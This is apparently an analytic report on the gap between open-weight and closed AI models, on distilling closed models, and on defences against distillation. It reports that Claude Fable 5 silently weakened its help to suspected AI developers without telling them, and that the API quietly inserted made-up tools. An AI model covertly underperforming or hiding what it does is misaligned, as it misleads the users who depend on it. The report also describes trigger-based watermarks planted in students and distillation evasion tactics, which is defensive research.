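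The gap may be larger still on ordinary work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design and short research reports. The closed models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, and the open-weight models struggled even with those. Each model had only one attempt per task, so the trial is too small to estimate the gap in months.

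### Four months, or six, or seven

The most careful general measurement comes from Epoch AI. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that model. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in ability averaged 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

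"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Every ECI score has a margin of error, so Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Under the stricter rule, for example, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. Moonshot released it on April 20, 2026, and it scored 151.6. That was above the 150.0 GPT-5 scored in August 2025 but below the 153.5 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored on November 18, 2025, so the lag is counted from Gemini 3 Pro.

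An eight-point gap is also larger than four months suggests. It is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A rival improving at OpenAI's pace would need about that long to gain eight points, and OpenAI's own models would have improved further by then.

In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months from 2023 to December 2025. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. The longest was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. This comparison treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point.

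The comparisons behind these two averages overlap a great deal, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But they use different periods and different rules for a match, so they don't show that Chinese developers cut their lag from seven months to four in 2026. Epoch AI's earlier average for open-weight models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by that measure the gap has grown slightly.

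Other sources disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows it falling from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months more recently. AISI also found that the gap in security has narrowed since January to September 2025, when newly released open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind. But the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Part of the disagreement comes from the starting point. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 less than four weeks apart, but Raschka puts R1 only 130 days behind, so a trend that starts from V3 will look much better for open models than one that starts from R1.

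Lags vary too much between releases for a short trend to mean much. Raschka's release-day lags range from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 for Ergo, which Amazon released as open weights on December 1, 2026. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024. Ergo was the best American open-weight model but trailed the best Chinese one by about three months. Amazon has plenty of money and chips, so these alone evidently don't close the gap.

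A small gap can also be brief. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis expected the gap between the best open and closed models on its general index to fall from 12 points to 3 once the weights were out. Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five days later.

Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its general index between versions, which is why Raschka used its other index. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the general index in September, but *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists it at 53 on October 23, two points below K3.1 Pro.

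### The leaders and one another

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't download each other's best models, yet they are closer to one another in performance than most open-weight developers are to any of them. Mantell and Stewart report that in late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI with 169 points, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166.

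The leading model then changed within weeks. On October 28, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the Artificial Analysis index, although only selected users had access to the model. On November 9, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. By November 17, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

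Some of these changes are too small to mean much. Epoch AI estimates a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5, with which it had shared first place, and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Fable 5.1, which scored three points lower. A difference of a point or two could therefore easily be measurement error, while Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra probably was not.

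The rotation shows that a company can reach the top without a rival's weights, but not that the companies copied each other. GPT-6.2 Astra came out at most eight days after Fable 5.2, which is less time than the K2 Team's much smaller post-training project took. OpenAI must therefore have done nearly all the work before it could query Fable 5.2.

OpenAI and Anthropic could still have learned from each other's earlier models. Companies' scores would stay close together if each company copied its rivals' previous generation, but also if each worked alone with similar chips and read the same papers. The order of releases looks the same in both cases, so we can't infer from it how much copying there was.

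Google's experience suggests that seeing rivals' models is not enough to match them quickly. Google was near the top in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and did not get as close again until Gemini 4 Argon, which it released to the public on October 13. During those eight months, it could observe every Claude and GPT model on sale, and it had its own chips. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September, nine points below Argon. But Flash models are Google's smaller, cheaper ones, so the company was probably not as far behind as that score suggests.

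The difference between this group and the open-weight developers is also less clear than the averages suggest. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-5.6 Sol within one point of Claude Fable 5, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, within three. Kimi K3's developer was then about as close to Anthropic as Google was to the leaders in October, though the October comparison uses a different index.

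### Claude Mythos Preview

Rivals can normally buy a new model's answers as soon as it comes out, but Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend important software. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. If rivals depend heavily on a leader's outputs, they should have taken longer than usual to match Mythos Preview.

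OpenAI took little or no time to catch up with Mythos Preview in hacking ability. It put GPT-5.5 on sale on April 23. AISI says both models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. They also score close together on Cyber ECI, Epoch AI's security version of the ECI.

| Model | First available | Who could use it | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Any customer | 157 |
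| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Any customer | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Selected organisations | 165 |
| GLM-5.3 | By mid-September 2026 | Anyone, with weights | 160 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Any customer | 171 |

OpenAI could not have trained GPT-5.5 on Mythos Preview's answers in a few weeks, even with access to them, so the two companies had evidently been working towards the same capability separately. By September both were selling models that scored higher than Mythos Preview.

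Open-weight developers took longer. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that their progress had settled the argument over whether to restrict Mythos. That was premature, because AISI's results the following month showed the best open-weight model to be no better than Opus 4.6. Anthropic conceded the point on September 29. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks by itself.

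Epoch AI's tests support this in part. GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. But it scored 160 on Cyber ECI, five points below Mythos Preview. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares it to the closed models of six to seven months earlier, counting back from October 16. GLM-5.3 was already out by September 17, when a US government agency published its own test of the model, so the gap at release was at least four weeks shorter.

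AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger defences, and that neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro in October. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, an open-weight developer had matched Mythos Preview after about six and a half months. Anthropic's judgement of GLM-5.3 implies a shorter time, five months or a little more.

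Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Twelve months now looks much too long, but whether the estimate as a whole was too cautious depends on which of the two matches one accepts.

A lead of five to six and a half months is within AISI's usual range of four to seven months, which it measured on models that anyone could buy. So restricting Mythos Preview's outputs may have lengthened the lead a little, but not by enough to notice. The jump from earlier models was unusually large, and followers with access to Mythos Preview's answers might still have needed longer than usual to catch up, or the answers might have helped them catch up sooner. Nobody can observe what Zhipu and Moonshot would have done with access.

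GPT-5.5 is a useful comparison because companies have been able to buy its answers since April. If those answers had helped followers a lot, GLM-5.3 should have overtaken it. By mid-October GLM-5.3 had not done so on Cyber ECI, though it trailed by only two points and some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

But GPT-5.5 also makes this a poor test of whether a follower can catch up without a leader's outputs. Once OpenAI was selling a model nearly as good as Mythos Preview, a follower could learn from that model's outputs instead. Anthropic also put Fable 5 on general sale in June, although it says the model's safeguards hindered Zhipu. In a clean test, every company with a given capability would withhold it long enough that a follower had to work without any of their outputs.

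### Imitation in other industries

Leads of a few months are short compared with those economists have found elsewhere. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) compares what it cost to develop 48 new products and bring them to market with what it cost a competitor to imitate them legally. The products came from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, and the costs included research, prototypes, plant and the start of production and marketing.

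On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long. But in about one case in seven, imitating the product cost at least as much as developing it, usually because the first company had know-how from related products that its rivals lacked. Competitors had imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Many of the others therefore gave their makers a much longer lead than any AI developer has had.

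Information about new products and processes spread faster than the products themselves. Mansfield (1985) surveyed 100 American companies in 13 manufacturing industries for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* Rivals generally learned of a company's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how the result worked within about a year. They learned from engineers who changed jobs or talked to one another, from suppliers and customers, from patent applications, and by taking products apart.

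DeepSeek's R1 paper and Anthropic's reported rebuilding of o1's method suggest that a year would be a long time for an AI method to stay secret. But despite early rumours about o1, no rival released a comparable model before OpenAI did, so knowing that a project exists may help rivals much less than seeing it succeed.

The 70% figure measures how long an imitator works rather than how far behind it finishes. Suppose a new model takes its first developer a year. An average imitator would then need 8.4 months, and would finish 8.4 months behind if it started on the day the leader released its model. A follower only three months behind must have started more than five months before that release, when it could not yet see the model it was supposedly imitating, or must have needed to change only the last part of a model it was already building.

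Nobody has published comparable costs for AI. The 65% figure from 1981 includes the cost of research, but Epoch AI's estimates for RoseTTAFold and R1 cover only the computing used in training, not researchers' pay or failed experiments.

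## Hiding outputs, altering them and banning their use

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from most customers, which lengthened its lead only a little, if at all. Developers usually prefer to sell a model and make its answers less useful for training.

### Hidden reasoning traces

In September 2024, OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning traces from customers and gave them a summary instead, partly to protect its lead. It also wanted to read the traces for signs that a model was manipulating its user, which works only if the model writes freely. OpenAI therefore didn't train the traces to follow its content rules, and didn't want customers to see them. To make up for hiding the traces, it trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from them in its answers, which rivals can also read.

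Anthropic at first showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning, in February 2025. Three months later, it began summarising the longest reasoning traces of its Claude 4 models, about 5% of the total. Anthropic's documentation page *Extended thinking* gives the purpose as "preventing misuse". Customers now never see Claude's raw reasoning, according to later documentation, and many models leave out even the summary unless they ask for it.

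Google also replaced Gemini's raw traces with summaries in 2025. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind calls the change "purely cosmetic" and says very few people read the traces in the Gemini app.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许 (2026), gives Anthropic's measurements of how much worse a student model performs when trained on summaries instead of full traces. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

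That difference is hard to interpret without the student's score before training, which the paper doesn't report. If the student started at 60%, the summaries produced 58% of the improvement that full traces did. If it started at 70%, they produced only 17%.

Hiding a model's reasoning also affects honest customers. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users say they relied on the reasoning traces to find a model's wrong assumptions and fix their prompts. They also complain that they can no longer check their bills. Anthropic also charges for the full trace. If Claude Opus 5 uses 8,000 tokens to reason and 200 to answer, the customer pays 20 cents for the hidden reasoning and half a cent for the answer.

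Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, objected for similar reasons when OpenAI began hiding reasoning traces. Customers who need to see the traces can use an open-weight model, so a developer that hides them to slow its rivals may also lose some customers to those rivals.

Hiding the reasoning traces didn't stop people from trying to recover them. Claude's API returns the reasoning encrypted, and the customer's software sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a new check that rejects a request if the earlier conversation has changed. The check applies to all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For four other models, it applies only to accounts opened since August 31, 2026.

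Some legitimate software also changes earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation or add a tool. Its developers have to either adapt it or let Claude continue without the earlier reasoning, and continuing that way can use many more tokens. Users of Anthropic's own Claude Code don't have to do anything, so the extra work falls on companies that build their own agents on Claude, including some that compete with Claude Code.

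In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that distillers were collecting around 90% to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. Anthropic calls this early evidence, and it can count only the extraction it detects.

The remaining data could still be useful. If a rival had been collecting 100 billion tokens of reasoning, a 90% cut would leave it with 10 billion, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used to train its Qwen student models to reason. A 99% cut would leave it with 1 billion.

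### Altered answers

A developer could also show customers reasoning that is correct but hard to learn from. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second model rewrite each reasoning trace before the customer saw it. The rewriter had to keep the answer correct and the text coherent while making the trace a poor training example. To choose the rewriter's instructions, the researchers had another model propose candidates, trained small student models on the resulting traces, and kept the instructions that reduced the students' performance most.

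The most effective instruction reduced student models' accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on two sets of mathematics problems. More capable students lost more accuracy. This is encouraging for developers because the students tested had only 1 to 3 billion parameters, and a serious rival would train a much larger model.

The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on one set and 22% on the other, because the rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A frontier developer probably wouldn't get that gain, because the rewriter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was much larger than the teacher, with about 120 billion parameters to the teacher's 7 billion. Anthropic, for example, doesn't have a much stronger model to correct its best one. It would also have to pay to generate each trace twice.

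Ma and colleagues used the same technique to watermark student models. In 10% of the traces, the rewriter adds a secret association between a trigger and a response. The developer can later include the trigger in questions to a suspected copy and check whether the model gives that response.

| Student | Detected with 5 questions | Detected with 20 questions | False alarms with 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
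| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 55% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 98% | 100% | 0% |

A watermark doesn't prevent copying, but it could show that a particular model was trained on Claude's answers, which is evidence the accusations against Chinese developers lack. It wouldn't prove that the model's developer had bought the answers, since they could have come from ordinary web pages.

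Rewriting changes the text that every customer gets. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, propose a method that leaves each customer's answers as good and as varied as before. A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, and software generates the randomness from a starting number called a seed. Normally, if 100 accounts each ask for a proof that √2 is irrational, they get 100 different seeds and a variety of proofs. Under the new method, the developer sorts questions into groups by meaning and sets

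seed = *f*(question's group, number of questions this account has asked in that group).

All 100 accounts then get the same seed for their first question about √2, so they receive much the same proof. An honest customer with one account notices nothing, because its next question in the group gets a different seed. But a copier that spreads its questions over many accounts collects many near-duplicates.

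In the simplest case, the model takes no questions and just produces samples, and a copier takes *T* samples from each of *K* accounts. The upper limit on how much worse a student model does on new data than on its training data normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*KT*). With shared seeds, every account returns the same samples, so the limit shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*T*. For a copier with 50 accounts, the limit is then about seven times as high.

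Diao and colleagues tested the method with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher. They had similar questions share a seed only 70% of the time, to allow for mistakes in sorting them.

| Student and test | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on answers with shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
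| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH (competition problems) | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The student models still kept between 56% and 81% of the improvement. Diao and colleagues also expect the method to work less well against a copier that wants a broad range of skills, since its questions fall into more groups. Academics who test a model from many accounts would get less varied answers without knowing why, so Diao and colleagues recommend that developers offer them separate access.

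How well any of these defences works depends on what the test assumes about the copier. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue that a fair test has to state how many requests the copier can make, how many different questions it has and which API features it can use. The test should also let the copier process the answers on its own computers, because no developer can prevent this. If a defence makes answers worse, honest customers will have to ask again, so the copier should get at least as many attempts as those customers need.

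Libon and colleagues applied these rules to an earlier defence that had seemed to cut students' accuracy by about 40% while lowering the teacher's by 20%. Under some reasonable assumptions, the students' accuracy fell by only a few percent. The researchers warn that a developer or regulator who trusts the original figure may neglect better protection.

Ma and colleagues tested students whose developers processed the rewritten traces before training, and those students did even worse. But their study, like most others, assumes that the copier asks each question once. Neither they nor Diao and colleagues tested students that were then trained with reinforcement learning, which might recover some of the lost performance.

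Anthropic has already altered what some customers receive. According to Libon and colleagues, Claude Code's leaked source code showed that Anthropic's API could add made-up tools to a session's hidden instructions without telling the user. A rival that trained on records of such sessions would presumably teach its model to call tools that don't exist.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had a more controversial safeguard. If a customer seemed to be developing a frontier language model, the safeguard would make Fable 5's help less effective without notifying the customer. It targeted AI research rather than distillation, which Anthropic handled by openly passing requests to another model. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

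*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objects that Anthropic's filters have often caught harmless requests, so the true number would probably be higher. A researcher who got a poor result also couldn't tell whether the idea was bad or the safeguards had weakened the answer. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised two days after the release and promised to pass such requests visibly to Opus 4.8 instead.

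### Account checks and detection

Tens of thousands of similar requests for help with data analysis look suspicious when they come from hundreds of linked accounts, even if each request looks harmless on its own. Anthropic uses software to find such patterns and shares its findings with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. It also checks more carefully who is behind accounts for education, security research and start-ups, so honest students and researchers face more questions before they get access. By October 2026, it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt to extract reasoning, according to 许.

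Anthropic also blocks individual requests, and reports that its filter wrongly stops fewer than 0.1% of honest ones. But attempts at copying may be rare too. If they made up 1,000 of every million requests and the filter caught them all, at an error rate of 0.1% it would also stop about 1,000 honest requests, so about half of the requests it blocked would be honest. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests.

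Anthropic says it has also given up meaningful revenue by refusing to process trillions of tokens for distillers. At Opus 5's output price, each trillion would bring in $25 million, though much of the traffic was probably input, which is cheaper. Some of those customers will have gone to other developers, who then earn the money and have their models distilled instead. This is why Anthropic wants other developers and hosting companies to adopt similar defences, but each of them would also have to turn away paying customers.

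### Contracts, copyright and trade secrets

Anthropic's terms of service give it a claim against a customer who accepted them and then distilled Claude, but that claim is hard to enforce against a foreign company that bought access through a reseller. The terms also don't bind a developer that finds Claude's answers on the web.

Copyright probably does little to stop rivals from copying a model's outputs. American law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, and a model's answers often have none. Developers' terms also generally give customers whatever rights exist in the answers.

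Trade-secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An answer that anyone can buy hardly qualifies, but reasoning traces that a developer encrypts might. American law lets a company take apart a product it has bought but forbids it to obtain a secret by misrepresentation, so a case might depend on how the copier got its accounts. A developer that hides its traces may therefore improve its legal position even if some of them get out.

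### Government measures

Despite the accusations in the White House's April 2026 memorandum, the government had taken little binding action against distillation itself by December. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no comprehensive federal policy on distillation in mid-October. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still calling for a law and sanctions. A November report by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and another House committee also recommends penalizing illicit extraction.

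| Measure | Effect | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum | Sets out the accusation for federal agencies | Issued in April, with no comprehensive policy by mid-October |
| Entity List sanctions over distillation | Would restrict exports of American technology to the companies listed | None by mid-October; still a proposal in mid-November |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Would target foreign companies that copy American models | Not passed by mid-November |
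| China FIREWALL Act | Would stop federal agencies from using certain foreign models or software built on them | Introduced on October 1; still a bill in mid-October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Would bar the Defense Department from using many Chinese models and their derivatives | Still a proposal in mid-October |
| Chinese countermeasures | Not specified | Threatened in September if Washington acts |

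*Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026) reports that Congress was still considering additions to the defence bill on December 3. Zhou adds that David Sacks, who accused DeepSeek of copying in 2025, has suggested that companies' own defences may make government action less urgent.

Sanctions might not stop the copying. Zhipu was already on the Entity List when, according to Anthropic, it distilled Claude in June and July 2026, and in September it had the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Being on the list can make it harder for a company to get American chips, but it is unlikely to stop a company that already uses false accounts to buy answers.

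The procurement proposals would affect American companies too. The Senate's definition of a derivative covers models fine-tuned or distilled from a restricted model. Cursor and Thinking Machines, which both used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with permission, might have to prove to the Defense Department that their models did not derive "substantially" from it.

China's commerce ministry has not said what its countermeasures would be. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry as willing to discuss the matter and reports that U.S. and Chinese leaders have agreed to hold government talks on AI. China has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to advanced models. If the countermeasures included such limits, they would hurt companies such as Cursor more than Anthropic or OpenAI.

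### Ordinary research

Nathan Lambert objects that the campaign against distillation threatens ordinary research. Academics such as the OpenThoughts team use distillation, on a much smaller scale than the accused companies, to study how models learn and to build open ones. Researchers also have to distil models to test defences against distillation.

Most of this work can continue with open-weight teachers, which all three defence studies used. But researchers then can't study the closed models that matter most to the dispute, or check Anthropic's figures for its own defences. A law that treated distillation itself as the offence would do more damage, because it could also cover distillation from teachers whose licences allow it.

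Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate method but objects to competitors using false accounts to get abilities for a fraction of the development cost. If copying becomes too cheap, developers will have less reason to pay for original research.

Anthropic's other argument is that companies have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities. This is a real danger when anyone can download the weights, because removing a model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. But an equally capable open-weight model poses the same danger even if its developer copied nothing.

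### Refusing to sell

Rivals can't train on a model's answers if its developer doesn't sell access to them. By withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic hid nearly all of the model's answers but gave up most of the potential sales. Companies outside its access programme had to defend their software without the model, although Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

Rivals still learned from the announcement that a model could build complete attacks by itself, which might persuade a company to pay for a similar project. To hide that too, a developer would have to keep quiet about its best work while recruiting staff and raising money. Even then it might not succeed, since the Claude Code leak revealed test results for a model Anthropic had not released.

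A developer can still use a withheld model to write code, or to train a smaller model that it sells, as Anthropic reportedly did with internal versions of Opus. Customers then get part of the benefit, but rivals can buy the smaller model's answers and learn some of the same things from them.

Suppose a model would bring in $200 million a month. If the developer withholds it for five months, it loses $1 billion in sales, minus whatever those customers spend on its older models instead. If withholding the model means rivals take five months to catch up rather than four, the developer gives up as much as $1 billion in sales to extend its lead by one month, and it earns nothing from the model during those five months.

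## What a developer gains and loses by releasing weights

A developer that withholds a model gives up sales in the hope of a longer lead. One that publishes the weights gives up part of its lead, in return for benefits that mostly come later and are harder to count. The cost of helping imitators is

loss to imitation = monthly profit from the lead × months by which release shortens it.

Suppose a developer earns $100 million a month from a model for as long as no rival has an equal one. If rivals need four months to match the model without its weights but only one month with them, publishing the weights costs the developer three months of those earnings, or $300 million. If rivals could match it in a month anyway, by buying its answers to train on, reading papers and doing their own research, publishing costs the developer none of those earnings.

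Some rivals gain more from the weights than others. Suppose other frontier developers could take $60 million of a developer's monthly profit, and would match its model within a month with or without the weights. Followers could take the other $40 million, and would take four months to catch up without the weights but one month with them. Releasing the weights therefore costs the developer three months of $40 million, or $120 million. A developer can only guess at these numbers, because it can't both release and withhold the same model.

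### The same model from other sellers

A developer that publishes its weights can also lose customers to hosting companies that download and sell the same model. Copying from outputs doesn't cause this loss, because a student model trained on Claude's answers is a different model, which customers have to test before they switch.

Suppose the developer's $100 million monthly profit comes from selling 10 trillion tokens a month at $15 per million, with serving costs of $5 per million. Hosts with the same costs start offering the model at $6. If the developer matches that price and keeps all its customers, its profit falls to $10 million a month. In the first example, where rivals catch up after one month, the price cut costs the developer $90 million on top of the $300 million.

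Competition from hosts reduces the developer's profit even if rivals would have caught up in a month anyway. Two companies with equal models might each earn $35 million a month by selling 5 trillion tokens at $12 per million. At the hosts' price of $6, the developer would earn $5 million a month from the same sales. Over the three months after the rival catches up, it would lose another $90 million, bringing its total loss to $180 million, none of it due to imitation.

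Hosts don't always cut prices this far. Most of Kimi K3's first hosts matched Moonshot's own price, which Willison gives as $15 per million output tokens. Those hosts had little time to compete, and such a large model is expensive to run. A developer may also have lower costs than the hosts, because it has more users whose requests it can process together and it knows the model better.

Competition seems to have been harsher in China. BestHub, a site for software developers, reports that the cloud businesses Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud sold cheap coding subscriptions that ran on open models. The subscriptions undercut model developers that had released weights hoping to earn money from their own APIs.

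### Charging the hosts

Some developers now publish weights but limit who may sell access to them. 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese business article, compares the terms that five Chinese developers had set by late August.

| Developer | Terms |
|---|---|
| Moonshot | K3: hosting businesses with over $20 million in company revenue need an agreement |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max: large platforms need an agreement. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B has few conditions |
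| MiniMax | M2.7: no commercial use. M3: a $20 million revenue threshold instead |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro: the permissive MIT licence |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3-Flash: the MIT licence |

Moonshot's threshold is based on a company's total revenue, not its revenue from K3. A start-up that makes $19 million a year entirely from selling model access is exempt, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs an agreement before it sells any K3 tokens. SiliconFlow, which the article calls China's largest independent seller of tokens, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025, so the terms mainly affect the big cloud companies.

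Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3, according to Reuters reports summarised in 字母榜's *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026). In late August the talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not yet agreed on how to audit the number of tokens K3 produced. Some smaller cloud providers had already signed similar deals.

If a host sells a trillion output tokens at $15 per million, a 30% share of revenue gives Moonshot $4.5 million. Moonshot might make $7.5 million by serving those tokens itself at a 50% margin, but only if it had the chips. The share also limits price competition, because a host with costs of $7 per million tokens would have to charge at least $10 to break even after paying Moonshot.

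These agreements weren't yet bringing in much money by August. A month earlier, Dina (2026) had reported in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* that Goldman Sachs expected more Chinese developers to charge clouds for hosting. A developer can demand payment only if its model is clearly better than the free alternatives. If Moonshot asks for too much, a cloud can instead promote a DeepSeek model released under the MIT licence.

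### What release can bring in

The most immediate gain is wider use, especially for a developer that is short of chips. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* argues that publishing weights gives a company like Moonshot access to computing capacity that other companies have already paid for. If Moonshot can serve only half of the customers who want its model K3, hosts that serve the other half take no sales from it, a benefit that a developer with spare chips doesn't get.

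Outsiders may also improve the model by fixing bugs, adapting it to new chips and finding cheaper ways to run it. Meta lists seven software packages that run its open-weight Muse Spark Open, most of them built by others, and *SparDA*, which Zhipu did not pay for, shows how to speed up Zhipu's GLM-5.1. But a rival can use a published improvement too, and may benefit more than the developer if it serves more customers.

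It is less clear how much a developer learns from people who use its published weights. When customers use a closed model, the developer can see what they ask and where the model fails, subject to its privacy terms. A hosting company or hospital running its own copy normally sends nothing back. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cites academics who consider this a disadvantage of open release. The developer still sees what people choose to publish, such as fine-tuned versions and bug reports.

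Publishing weights can help with recruitment, since researchers like to work on models that others can study. For most staff, this is worth little compared with a lost lead. If release lets a company hire 20 researchers for $200,000 a year less each, it saves $4 million a year. The benefit could be much larger for the best-known researchers. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, so attracting even one such researcher without a package that large could make up for a small loss of lead.

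A release can also increase demand for other things the developer sells. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece (1986) used the term "complementary assets" for what else a company needs to make money from an invention, such as factories, distribution and service. If an invention is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever controls the complementary assets that are hard to get. EMI, the British company that developed the CT scanner, lost the market to companies such as General Electric, which had better sales and service for hospitals.

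For AI models, these assets include chips, data centres, business customers and popular apps. In August 2026, IBM and the hosting company Together AI had a $240 million agreement to build computing clusters on IBM's cloud, according to 字母榜. Together AI offers models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, so some of the income from those developers' work will go to companies that own the computers and already have the customers.

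A developer that owns such assets can profit from its own release. Suppose a cloud company releases a model and customers spend $1 billion running it, including $400 million on the company's own cloud. At a 30% margin, the company earns $120 million. But if three-quarters of that $400 million would otherwise have been spent running another open model on the same cloud, the release added only $30 million in profit.

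### How companies protect inventions

Two surveys of American industry suggest that secrecy is only one of several ways to profit from an invention, and often not the best. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick, Nelson and Winter, 1987) asked roughly 650 research managers to rate each method from 1 to 7. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) surveyed 1,478 laboratories run by manufacturers in 1994 and asked each laboratory what share of its inventions each method had been effective for.

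| Method | Levin: products | Levin: processes | Cohen: products | Cohen: processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Patents, to prevent copying | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |
| Manufacturing | – | – | 46% | 43% |

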